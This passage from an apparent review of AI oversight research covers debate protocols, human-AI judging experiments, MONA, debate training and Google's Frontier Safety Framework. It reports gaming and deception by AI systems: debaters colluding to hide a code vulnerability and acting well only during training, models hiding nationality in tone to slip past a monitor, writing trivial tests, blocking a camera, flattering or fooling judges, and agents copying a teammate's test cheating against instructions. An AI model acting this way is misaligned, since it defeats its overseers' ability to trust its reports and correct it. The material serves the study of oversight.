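Each further round adds another "there is" or "for every" and lets H settle harder questions. If the number of rounds can grow with the length of the question, perfect debaters can settle any problem in PSPACE. PSPACE contains every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if solving it would take longer than the age of the universe.

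Suppose the question is how many prime numbers there are below 2^100. There are about 10^30 numbers to check. The defender states the total and the count for the lower half of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too, and the challenger says which. The defender then splits that half, and so on. After a hundred rounds the dispute is about a single number. The judge only has to do some addition and subtraction and test whether that number is prime.

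However, both debaters must be able to count the primes. The theorem assumes they have unlimited computing power, which is one reason Irving and colleagues call it an analogy.

A liar can also defend one claim in one line of argument and its opposite in another. Shah and colleagues describe a remedy that Barnes and Christiano proposed, called cross-examination. A debater may question its opponent with the opponent's memory of the current debate erased. The opponent is penalised if its answer contradicts what it says in the debate. Cross-examination extends the theorem to an even larger class of problems, but still assumes debaters with unlimited computing power.

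### When neither side can find the flaw

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras dropped this assumption for the honest debater. In their protocols, the honest debater needs only a realistic amount of computation, even against a dishonest one with unlimited computation. Roughly, the defender writes out its reasoning in steps that a person could check, the challenger picks a step it considers wrong, and a person judges that step. The number of human judgments stays the same however long the reasoning is.

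Computer scientists have long known ways for a weak checker to verify the work of a single "prover" that is much stronger but untrusted. However, the main theorems require an exact mathematical definition of a correct answer, and they don't hold when correctness depends on human judgments that the checker can only ask for. Debate avoids this limitation by having two provers compete. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) has since extended some of the single-prover methods to computations that ask for such judgments.

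A constant number of judgments can still be large, because people disagree and the judge may have to sample many opinions on one disputed step. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) reproduces the version of the protocol for variable judgments. By the formula in that version, the judge would need millions of samples even if a small change in people's opinions changed the final answer by only the same amount. Theorists rarely try to make such constants small, so a practical version might need far fewer samples.

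The more serious limitation is that the defender has to write everything out. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the version of an argument that people can check may be impossibly long even when the AI system's own version is short. For research code, the defender would need documentation that answered every plausible objection in advance.

The obvious alternative is to divide the claim into subclaims and follow only one of them, as in the prime-counting debate. But a dishonest debater can exploit this with what researchers call an obfuscated argument. Suppose the defender claims that a very large number N is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows both debaters that N is not prime. The defender nevertheless divides the numbers from 2 up to the square root of N into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. One of these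 ten claims must be false, but to find it the challenger would have to factor N, and there is no publicly known efficient way to do this on an ordinary computer. The challenger therefore has to guess, and if it picks a true claim it loses, even though the test had already shown that the argument was flawed.

The defender doesn't need to know where the flaw is either. The judge can't simply reject a long argument when the challenger says there must be a mistake somewhere, because a dishonest challenger could say the same about a sound argument. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) reports that arguments with hard-to-find flaws had already turned up naturally in Beth Barnes's empirical work in 2020. The problem also affects iterated amplification.

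### Prover-estimator debate

In the 2025 protocol, the challenger becomes an estimator, which has to express reasonable uncertainty about where a flaw might be but no longer has to find it. The defender becomes a prover, which tries to show that the estimator's probabilities are wrong.

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives a probability that the answer is yes.
2. The prover bets that this probability is too high, too low or about right, and divides the claim into subclaims.
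3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, which together imply a new probability for the original claim. If the new probability differs from the old one, the prover gains points for having bet in the right direction and loses points for having bet in the wrong one.
4. The prover picks a subclaim, and the process repeats with the estimator's probability for it.
5. At the lowest level, a human judgment replaces the estimator's new probabilities and settles the last bet.

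In the example of the large number, the estimator can assign a 0% chance to N being prime and a 10% chance to each of the ten ranges containing the factor. Whichever range the prover picks probably won't contain the factor, so the estimator's probability will be off by only ten percentage points. If the prover divides that range into ten more, the error shrinks to about one point. The prover can't find a large error to bet on, so it earns very little from the obfuscated argument.

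Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two main results. The first is that an honest prover with a suitable argument can secure a minimum average reward against any estimator. The second is that for any dishonest prover, there is an estimator that uses not much more computation and keeps the prover's average reward close to the level justified by its share of correct answers. Given these results, if training reaches the right kind of equilibrium, the prover answers almost all questions correctly.

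A suitable argument has to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, for every ε, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of changing when each subclaim's answer has at most an ε chance of being wrong. A small ρ means that small doubts about the evidence cause only small doubts about the conclusion.

Suppose the question is whether most studies support a drug, and two thirds do. The majority would be lost if a quarter of the supporting studies, or a sixth of all studies, no longer supported the drug, so ρ = 4. In a mathematical proof with a hundred steps, a single error can invalidate the proof, so ρ = 100. A claim that every one of four thousand lines of code is correct is even more fragile, and a prover would do better to defend the code with many overlapping tests.

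Honest provers need stability to win, but the protocol protects against dishonest provers even without it. The protocol therefore rejects some correct arguments, which makes it safer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could give machine-checkable proofs for the mathematical parts of an argument and use debate for the other parts, where conclusions usually depend on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

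The guarantee has practical limits. It holds on average over many questions, so a particular answer can still be wrong. The bound on the estimator's computation contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims, and this factor is about a billion for ten subclaims. Nobody could run the procedure that the proof uses to construct the estimator, because it requires knowing the correct answers. The proof therefore shows that a good estimator exists, but not that training would find it. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that learning should be central to research on such oversight.

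The main theorem was also wrong at first, because the earlier preprint defined stability incorrectly. Three researchers who later joined as co-authors found and fixed the error. The corrected version dates from July 2026. By contrast, the 2023 protocol's main theorem about variable human judgments has a computer-checked proof.

### A simpler protocol with a hard limit

In October 2026, Li, Xun and colleagues, including Jonah Brown-Cohen of Google DeepMind, published a simpler protocol for the same kinds of problem in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. The defender divides a claim into subclaims and says which are true. The challenger can then object that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case a calculation determines whether the defender loses immediately. Otherwise, the challenger picks a subclaim at random, giving more weight to those that matter most to the conclusion,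 and the debate moves on to that subclaim.

Li and colleagues imagine an AI agent that has done a social science project and claims that most published papers support one of the project's assumptions. If the agent says that 66 of 99 papers do, but fewer than half really do, then about a quarter of those 66 claims must be false. A challenger who checks one at random therefore has about a one-in-four chance of finding a false one. If the agent says that only 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption, a single false claim could overturn the majority, and the challenger might have to check all 50 to find it. Instead of checking them, the challenger can object, and the agent loses.

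This improves on prover-estimator debate by making honesty each side's best strategy on every individual question, whatever the other side does. That should make training more stable. As in prover-estimator debate, the challenger only has to understand how the conclusion depends on the subclaims, and doesn't need to know which of them are false.

It can still take many debates to catch a lie. If each claim has 99 subclaims and there are five levels, the full argument has about 9.5 billion parts at the bottom level. With ρ = 4, one debate is guaranteed only a 1 in 4^5, or 1 in 1,024, chance of catching a false answer. Catching it with 95% probability could take about 3,000 debates, each ending in a human judgment. That is far less work than checking every part, but a lie that goes unpunished more than 99.9% of the time gives training a very weak signal.

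Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgment as a black box that it can query but not inspect. Finding a flaw then takes on the order of ρ^d judgments, where d is the number of levels. All earlier theoretical work on debate made this black-box assumption. Further progress will therefore require using some structure in how people judge, or perhaps the fact that the challenger can solve the same problems as the defender.

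### Questions without a checkable answer

Suppose the question is whether a laboratory should abandon a line of safety research. Debaters can argue about past results and costs, and a judge can check many of those claims. But the judge can't look up whether the research would have produced useful results in five years. The theorems treat human judgment at the end of each line of argument as the truth. If people have no sound opinion on those final questions, a debate can follow all the rules and still give an unsound answer.

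Irving and colleagues note that debaters can't usefully argue about how a coin landed if nobody reveals the coin. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), Jan Leike and colleagues asked whether debate's central claim holds beyond statements that are easy to fact-check, and whether people can judge accurately when the debaters are better than them at persuasion and deception. The later theorems don't settle either question.

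Some knowledge also has no short justification. A model that has seen ten thousand training runs may correctly predict that the next one will fail without being able to say why. Its opponent may then win the debate with a tidy argument that the run will succeed. Training on such verdicts would teach the model to favor claims it can explain over claims it has good reason to believe. Shah and colleagues say that amplified oversight should take into account reasons a model can't put into words, but most current methods rely on explanations. In some cases, it might help for the judge to check how often the model's similar predictions came true.

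### A judge with a consistent bias

Random mistakes are fairly easy to deal with. If each of 101 judges is right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 98% of the time. But if they all prefer longer answers, adding judges only makes the group more confident in its bias. Training makes this worse, because debaters that win by exploiting the bias learn to do it more often.

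Shah and colleagues list several biases that could affect raters, including a preference for answers that match their own beliefs. They suggest avoiding situations in which bias is extreme, or modelling the bias and correcting for it. Correcting for it requires telling bias apart from genuine preference, which is hard when nobody knows the right answer.

Debate gives the judge some protection, because an opponent can say that an answer is merely long. This works if the judge can recognise the bias once someone points it out. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) offers some hope that human judges can do this, but little that weaker AI judges can. Brown-Cohen and colleagues still list systematic human errors as a problem their protocol leaves open.

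### Debaters that cooperate

Two copies of a model might agree to take turns winning and never expose each other's flaws. If they care only about their scores, this deal shouldn't last, because each would average zero and could do better by exposing a flaw when it was supposed to lose. Irving and colleagues (2018) argue more generally that repeating a game in which one side's gain is the other's loss creates no incentive to cooperate. According to *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (2026), however, their paper mentions this feature of the game only briefly and doesn't analyse it formally.

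The argument fails if the debaters have a shared goal besides winning points. Suppose the defender's code contains a hidden vulnerability that is worth v points to each debater if the company deploys it. If the challenger exposes the vulnerability, it wins the debate and gets 1 point. If it stays silent and loses, it gets v − 1 points, so silence is better when v is greater than 2. The debaters are especially likely to share such a goal because they are copies of one model.

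Training discourages the challenger from staying silent, because it loses points for every flaw it misses. But a model that behaves well in training and cooperates with its copy only once it is in use would avoid this penalty. This is especially dangerous if the company trusts any output the challenger doesn't object to.

Shah and colleagues discuss a similar danger, in which an AI judge colludes with the model it is judging. Most of their remedies could also be tried on debaters. Developers can plant flaws in realistic outputs and see whether the other model reports them. They can also reword outputs and remove irrelevant details, which makes it harder for the models to exchange hidden signals. A protocol with only one prover would avoid collusion between debaters altogether.

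Correct verdicts don't rule out manipulation either. Holland and colleagues show that a debater can win honestly and still choose, order and frame true claims to serve a purpose of its own. In a debate about whether a safety test was sound, for instance, it could support the right answer with examples that also make the safety team look careless. In the researchers' mathematical model, a debater slightly shifts the probabilities it reports to convey information about an unrelated question. Each shift is too small to change the verdict, but the total information conveyed can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. They propose checking for small deviations that persist over several rounds, which makes this strategy harder but gives the judge more work.

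## Experiments on AI-assisted oversight

To test whether AI help improves a judge's decisions, experimenters need questions whose answers they know but the judge doesn't. Most experiments therefore use exam questions, programming problems or factual claims that someone has already checked. The judge should also be weaker than the AI system that helps, as people will be when they supervise very capable AI. Many researchers use a smaller AI model as the judge, because models are cheaper than people and can judge far more cases.

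*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes an early experiment in which people worked on difficult tasks with the help of an unreliable chatbot. Participants did substantially better than the chatbot alone, and better than they did without it. Later researchers tried more structured kinds of help, especially debate.

### Debates before weaker judges

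*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) compared debate with simpler arrangements on nine sets of two-choice questions, using 128 questions from each set. Gemini 1.5 Pro made the arguments, and the judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro and three weaker models.

In a debate, two copies of the model argued for opposite answers over three rounds. In "consultancy", a single copy argued for one answer, and the judge could question it. The researchers made the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time, to imitate the worst case of human feedback, in which raters can't tell good advice from bad. They also had each judge answer alone. The results depended on the type of question.

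| Type of question | Debate compared with consultancy | Debate compared with the judge answering alone |
|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension, where only the debaters see the text | Better | Better, except with the weakest judge |
| Maths, logic, science and general knowledge, with nothing hidden | Better | Better for GPT-3.5, no clear difference for Gemini 1.0 Pro, worse for the weakest and strongest judges |
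| Questions about images | Better | No clear difference |

Debate beat consultancy, but the comparison is weak because half of the consultants argued for a false answer and nobody rebutted them. Kenton and colleagues themselves call consultancy a weak baseline. Compared with a judge answering alone, which is a harder baseline to beat, debate clearly helped only when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see. Even then, judges did better when they read the text themselves. A very capable AI system will usually have better skills than its supervisor, not just an extra document, and debate made little difference on the questions that imitate a gap in skill.

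The better evidence for debate comes from experiments in which the model chose which answer to defend. The consultant picked the right answer on 88% of the reading questions, 84% of the questions with nothing hidden and 71% of the image questions. Judges found it about equally convincing whether it was right or wrong. A model trained on such verdicts would be rewarded about as much for wrong answers as for right ones. When a second debater opposed the model's choice, judges caught wrong answers much more often, though they also rejected more of the right ones.

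Much of the trouble came from the judges. The researchers read 12 debates about logic puzzles in which their strongest judge had reached the wrong verdict. Eleven of the errors came from the judge's faulty logic, and the losing debater had often already pointed out the flaw.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) examined what determines whether debate helps. They tested five pairs of models, each with a strong debater and a weaker judge, on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. One copy of the stronger model proposed a solution, and another copy, the critic, was free to agree or disagree with it. The researchers scored the judges on how well they recognised both correct and incorrect solutions.

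For three of the pairs, the critic raised this score by 14 to 16 percentage points over consultancy, although simpler instructions halved the gain for one of them. The critic made no difference for the other two pairs. It helped when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and when the judge checked its claims. In the two pairs that showed no gain, the critic and judge were about equally good at this, and the judge tended to repeat the critic's opinion without testing it.

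Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge. But before relying on an AI critic, a company could easily apply the test by measuring the critic and judge on cases with known answers. Most of the gain came from judges approving fewer wrong solutions, which is the more useful improvement for training because approving a flaw teaches the model to repeat it. A single critique worked about as well as a full debate with rebuttals. This means the help can take less computation, but it leaves the more elaborate theory of debate with little experimental support from finished models.

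People may be better judges of debates than small models. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, 507 people judged claims about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, in three turns of at most 100 words. About half of the judges started with a false belief about the general topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser left it roughly unchanged (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

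Guessing between two answers would give 50% accuracy, so debate mostly made up for these judges' poor initial accuracy and didn't make them reliable. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies advanced AI, has suggested using several judges. Groups of human judges did better, and weighted voting raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. None of the group methods significantly helped AI judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance.

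### When to ask people, and what to show them

Even where AI is the better judge overall, people can improve its judgments if they make different mistakes. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this on fact-checking at Google DeepMind. They took 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to users, each of which skilled raters had marked as accurate or inaccurate. An AI fact-checker searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict, 50 times per sentence. The researchers treated its most common verdict as its answer, and the share of valid runs that agreed with that verdict as its confidence.

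The AI fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time. People recruited online were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% by majority vote. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the human majority. Sending just these sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

The gain is small because people were about 11 points better on only about 15% of the sentences, which adds 1.6 points overall. Jain and colleagues picked the 62% cut-off because it gave one of the best results on these same sentences, so the gain on new sentences might be smaller.

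They then asked what the AI should show the people who rate the difficult sentences. Nine groups each saw different parts of its work, and a tenth saw none of it. Without help, individual raters were right 69.3% of the time on the 280 sentences. The only help that clearly improved on this was showing raters the AI's search results and selected quotations without its reasoning or verdict, which raised their accuracy to 73.3%. This help raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences where the AI's own verdict was correct, and raters who had it did no worse than those without help where the verdict was wrong.

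Showing raters the AI's verdict along with its reasoning or a confidence score caused over-reliance. Raters who saw the evidence, reasoning and verdicts were right 86% of the time when the AI was right, but they did significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. Overall, they were not measurably more accurate than unaided raters. One group saw a small version of debate, with one AI-written case for "accurate" and another for "inaccurate". This caused no over-reliance, but it didn't help, and the raters may have ignored it.

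In a larger round, Jain and colleagues combined the AI's confident verdicts with majority votes from people who had seen the evidence, and reached 91.3%. Some of the improvement over 89.3% probably came from practice, because earlier participants could take part again. In a later round, the combination reached 90.3% without any help for the raters. By then, showing them evidence no longer improved their accuracy, and showing them verdicts and confidence scores made it worse. A company would therefore have to keep testing its AI assistant as its reviewers gained experience.

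Fact-checking may also be an unusually favourable case. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports that combining human and AI judgments on a wider range of tasks beat AI alone by only 0.4 percentage points. People were right and the AI wrong on just 8.9% of items, so even choosing perfectly whom to trust could have added at most 8.9 points. That margin will probably shrink as AI judges improve. Jain and colleagues would still keep people involved, partly because an AI rater might sabotage its ratings and partly because human values change and AI can't learn the changes without asking people.

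### Approving steps instead of rewarding outcomes

Debate and fact-checking help an overseer judge a given output. An agent that works on a project for days poses another problem, because an early choice that looks harmless may serve only to make later results look good. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose a training method that doesn't reward such plans, even if the overseer would never notice them.

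They call these plans multi-step reward hacking. Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way that the designers wouldn't want if they understood it, and in the multi-step kind, this takes at least two steps working together. MONA stands for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval". An overseer looks ahead and rates how useful each action is likely to be, and training uses that rating rather than what happened later.

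Suppose the agent is in situation s_i at step i of a task with T steps. Training favours the action a_i that gives the highest value of the following:

| Ordinary reinforcement learning | MONA |
|---|---|
| r(s_i, a_i) + E[ Σ γ^(j−i) · r(s_j, a_j) ], summed over all later steps j = i+1, …, T | r^I(s_i, a_i) + r^A(s_i, a_i) |

On the left, r is the reward for a step, E is the average over what might happen next, and γ is a number up to 1 that gives later rewards less weight. On the right, r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is the overseer's approval. The overseer's forecast replaces the sum over later steps.

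For example, a research agent might have to choose a test set. The overseer gives a clean test set an approval of 0.8. It gives one that overlaps with the training data 0.7, because it misses the overlap but finds the choice slightly odd. The final chart later earns a reward of 0.3 with the clean set and 0.9 with the leaky one. If γ is 1 and there are no other rewards, ordinary reinforcement learning compares the totals, 1.1 and 1.6, and trains the agent to pick the leaky set. MONA compares only the approvals, 0.8 and 0.7, and trains it to pick the clean set, even though nobody has noticed the leak. But if the overseer had given the leaky set the higher approval, MONA would have trained the agent to pick that one.

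Farquhar and colleagues prove a general version of this. Under MONA, an agent has an incentive to influence its current reward and approval, but not later situations or rewards. So it can still gain by persuading the overseer to approve a bad step. MONA also removes only an incentive that training would otherwise create, so a model that had acquired a long-term goal some other way might still follow a multi-step plan.

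The researchers tried the method in three artificial settings, each of which offered a way to cheat over several steps.

In the first experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming task and then wrote code that had to pass them. Another model rewarded the tests for being valid and correct, but didn't check whether they covered the whole problem. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write tests that all had the same correct answer, so that almost any code could pass. It earned a high reward, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. The model trained with MONA earned less reward and wrote better code. The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer at the start, because it was otherwise too good at these tasks for training to improve it much.

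In the second setting, a model rewrote invented loan applications without the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. Ordinary reinforcement learning produced a model that scored higher than it could have without using nationality, yet the monitor found almost nothing. The model had hidden the nationality in its tone, describing a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an English applicant's identical finances with doubt. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, its performance fell sharply. The model trained with MONA scored about as well as possible without knowing the nationality, and the swap didn't affect it.

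The loan result does not clearly show that a model learned to evade a monitor. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the model still hid the information in its tone. They suspect that it was already reluctant to mention nationality beforehand. The run still shows that ordinary training can teach a model to hide information in text that looks clean to a monitor.

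The third setting is a small grid on which an agent earns a point for pushing a box into a hole. The episode ends when a camera detects a box falling in. An agent can cheat by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both into the hole. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), a reproduction of this test, reports cheating rates of 91.5% with ordinary reinforcement learning and 0.0% with MONA. That comparison used perfect approval, which no real overseer would give. Farquhar and colleagues also tested faulty approval, which made the agent less reliable at the task. Even with large errors, they could find a compromise that worked without cheating, in which the agent was trained to look a limited number of steps ahead.

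Approval stops working if it depends on real outcomes. In the loan task, the researchers based approval on the result of a final decision made by a fixed copy of the model. The agent quickly learned to write summaries whose tone led this copy to use nationality after all. Asking better forecasters for approval can cause a similar problem. Traders in a prediction market might foresee that a biased summary would score well and rate it highly, without the overseer learning why.

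MONA's main drawback is that an agent can learn only strategies whose value the overseer can foresee. Farquhar and colleagues think AlphaGo's Move 37 would be difficult or impossible to learn with MONA. Their experiments don't measure how much this limit would reduce performance on useful work, because the extra reward in these settings came from cheating. In January 2025 they advised against using MONA for the systems of the time, because developers could probably still detect and fix reward hacking in them. MONA also doesn't prevent cheating in a single step, such as writing code that contains the expected answer to each test.

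MONA is attractive for long research tasks because each choice has to look sensible to someone who doesn't know how the experiment turned out. The agent gets no extra reward for a choice whose only merit is that it produces a flattering final chart. The drawback is that good researchers learn a lot from surprising results, and under MONA a surprising success can't directly teach the agent to repeat the gamble that led to it. The overseer first has to understand the success and start approving similar gambles.

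The method also needs many approvals. Farquhar and colleagues say that each step should be small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately, and a long project might have a thousand such steps. People couldn't rate them all for many agents at once, so in practice AI would have to help. This task would be easier than usual for the AI, because it would only need to catch what is wrong with one step.

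### Training models by debate

In the debates described so far, the researchers only instructed already trained models to argue, whereas Irving and colleagues intended debate as a way to train models. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported an early success with this approach, but again on reading comprehension, with a judge who saw only the parts of the story that the debaters quoted.

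*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder test by a Google DeepMind team. The team trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics using reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which an AI judge replaces human raters. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed throughout training. On its own, the judge solved about 67% of the problems. The model being trained started slightly below that and soon overtook it.

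The researchers compared three kinds of training:

- **Judge alone.** The model writes a solution, the judge votes on it eight times, and the share of votes in favour is the reward r.
- **Debate.** A second copy of the model first writes a critique of the solution. The solver gets r and the critic gets 1 − r.
- **Answer key.** The model gets a reward only if its final answer is correct. This gives a rough upper limit for the other two.

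On new problems, accuracy peaked at 72.6% with the judge alone, 74.7% with debate and 77.3% with the answer key. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the answer key, but this was a gain of only about two percentage points. Kenton and colleagues consider what happened after the peak more important.

With the judge alone, the model's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, because it had learned to insert comments that imitated the judge or a critic. These comments appeared in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60%. The judge's replies shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial. With debate, this form of cheating didn't become common, and accuracy stayed near its peak. This stability is valuable in fields without known correct answers, where a developer can't tell when accuracy has peaked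 and training should stop.

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) also reports that AI judges without special training are easy to exploit in mathematics, which makes the baseline's collapse less surprising.

The critics behaved much worse than the theory of debate suggests. In early runs without a word limit, they wrote at great length and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long critiques. The researchers fixed this by limiting critiques to between 50 and 150 words. They think that debate training leads current models to fool the judge by default, unless developers impose restrictions like this one. But 150 words may be too few to explain a subtle error.

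In another experiment, the researchers weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to under fifty words. The critic then invented quotations from the solution and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem. Adding an extra round for the solver to reply brought accuracy nearly back to the level with the normal judge, even though the solver's replies also used capital letters and accusations.

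The team then checked whether the critic could recognise more than it conveyed to the judge. The critic learned to classify solutions accurately as right or wrong when trained with the answer key, but it improved only slowly when trained to convince the judge of the correct verdict. Being able to recognise a flaw doesn't necessarily enable a critic to convince a weaker judge that the flaw exists.

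The researchers also told the solver to give wrong answers, but training overrode the instruction, and the solver's accuracy recovered to about the same peak as before. They say that an instruction in the prompt is a mild form of misalignment. A goal that a model learned in training might be much harder to remove.

Kenton and colleagues discuss a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues that went less well. Accuracy also rose, but critics increasingly exploited the judge with spurious objections. That experiment used easier problems and limited how much the model could reason, so the two results are hard to compare. The Google DeepMind result is still good evidence that debate can make training against a weak AI judge more robust. It doesn't yet show that this works for research plans or safety arguments, where no final answer settles who was right. The judge and the trained model also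 had similar designs and training data, and a human judge would have different weaknesses.

### Agents that copy a teammate's cheating

A debate rewards one model for exposing another's mistakes. Agents that work in a team may have no such reward, and they constantly read and reuse one another's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) examines how these agents behave when a teammate cheats. It covers 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six commercial models, most of them on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

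Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code to get around the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test or report the fault. A cheating agent wrote code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams, each agent could read a file of its teammates' earlier submissions, where an automatic check labelled code as accepted if it passed the tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the file, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Copying can't explain all the cheating, because 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated when their instructions stated that code passing the visible tests would be accepted.

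Seeing one accepted cheat by a teammate raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% for gpt-5.6-luna and from 17% to 58% for gpt-5.6-terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a teammate's accepted cheat.

The experiment most relevant to AI oversight replaced the automatic check with an AI reviewer that read the code. The reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats. The next worker then saw the cheat in the shared file, almost always labeled as rejected, and 59 of the 172 workers cheated anyway. Vaid doesn't describe a matching group that saw no cheat, so it isn't clear how many of the 59 would have cheated regardless. Even so, when rejected work stays in a shared file, other agents can see from it how to pass the test.

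Warnings from honest agents worked best when they came early. After one warning in the team's chat, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat they saw had no label, but 82% cheated when the system had already accepted it. A line saying an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. Vaid thinks this timing helps explain why whistleblowers couldn't stop the cheating in Paglieri and colleagues' simulated conference.

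In networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the work of six neighbours, warnings held the cheating rate to 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% without them. Cheating didn't spread to other problems in these networks, where all 3,055 agents that went on to a second problem followed the rule. In a separate experiment, however, agents that had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation (70% compared with 32%). This difference largely disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

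These results are a poor guide to how often agents cheat in ordinary work, because honest code could never pass every test and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. All of the tasks were programming problems. The models' weights stayed fixed, so Vaid couldn't test whether training on accepted cheats would make the habit permanent.

The experiments also didn't test debate or any other arrangement that rewards an agent for catching a cheat. Vaid prompted a model to write the warnings, so their success doesn't show how often agents would warn one another unprompted. The simplest remedy is to remove rejected cheats from the shared file before other agents read it, but Vaid didn't test this.

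## The thresholds for AI that accelerates or automates AI research

Agents that copy a teammate's cheating do little harm in programming exercises but could do far more when building the next generation of AI, because flaws in that work can carry over into later models. Two of the critical capability levels in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* apply to this kind of work, machine-learning research and development (ML R&D).

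### Speeding research up and taking it over

A model reaches the acceleration level if it "has been used to accelerate AI development" and this has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate. It reaches the automation level if it can do all the work of "any team of researchers at Google focused on improving AI capabilities" at roughly the same total cost. Google defines both levels in version 3.1, where it also recommends how well to protect a model's weights at each level.

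The security recommendations follow a scale from RAND, an American research organisation. For models that cross a misuse threshold, such as the one for cyberattacks, Google recommends "level 2+", which is RAND's level 2 plus protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. It recommends level 3 for models that cross the acceleration threshold and level 4 for those that cross the automation threshold. Level 3 may include measures that stop any one person from accessing the model's weights on their own. Level 4 may also include isolating the weights and strengthening data centre security. Google adopts only the goals of each RAND level and expects the measures to change substantially.

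The case for level 3 is that someone who stole such a model could use it to build still more powerful ones. Society might then find it much harder to adapt, with lasting consequences. However, Google expects the acceleration to come from several models built into a company's working methods, so a thief with only the weights would get only part of the benefit. Google sees this as a reason against security measures that would greatly slow innovation.

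At the automation level, someone who stole the model's weights could largely do without the company's researchers. With enough computers, a person or even another AI system that had the weights could soon reach capabilities far beyond those in the other thresholds. Google thinks this could be catastrophic if nobody has an effective defence against rapidly improving AI. It therefore recommends exceptional security despite the cost, but stresses that the whole field would have to adopt it.

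### How the wording changed

Both thresholds date from the first version of the Framework, but Google has rewritten them twice.

| Version | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (May 2024) | Could significantly accelerate research at a leading laboratory if widely used, for example by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress, or could do the same for other research groups | Could fully automate AI research and development at a fraction of the cost of human labour |
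| 2.0 (February 2025) | Can be used, or has been used, to make AI progress substantially faster than in 2020–2024, for example twice as fast | Can fully automate AI research and development at a competitive cost, compared with people who use AI tools |
| 3.0 (September 2025) | Has been used to make AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate | Can fully automate the work of any Google team that works on AI capabilities, at a comparable total cost |
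| 3.1 (April 2026) | Unchanged | Unchanged |

The early versions included a number, but only as an example. Google mentioned a threefold speed-up in 2024, changed it to a doubling in February 2025, and removed the number that September.

The figure fell from three to two, but it also changed from measuring algorithmic progress to measuring total AI progress, which depends on computing power too. If better algorithms and more computing power each normally contributed half of total progress, tripling algorithmic progress alone would make total progress (3 + 1) / 2 = 2 times as fast, so the first two versions would set about the same bar.

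The change from "could" to "has been used" matters more. Until September 2025, a model could reach the lower threshold through its capabilities alone, but since then it has had to change the actual pace of research first. In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) explain the new definitions only in general terms, writing that Google "sharpened" them to identify the threats that need the strictest governance.

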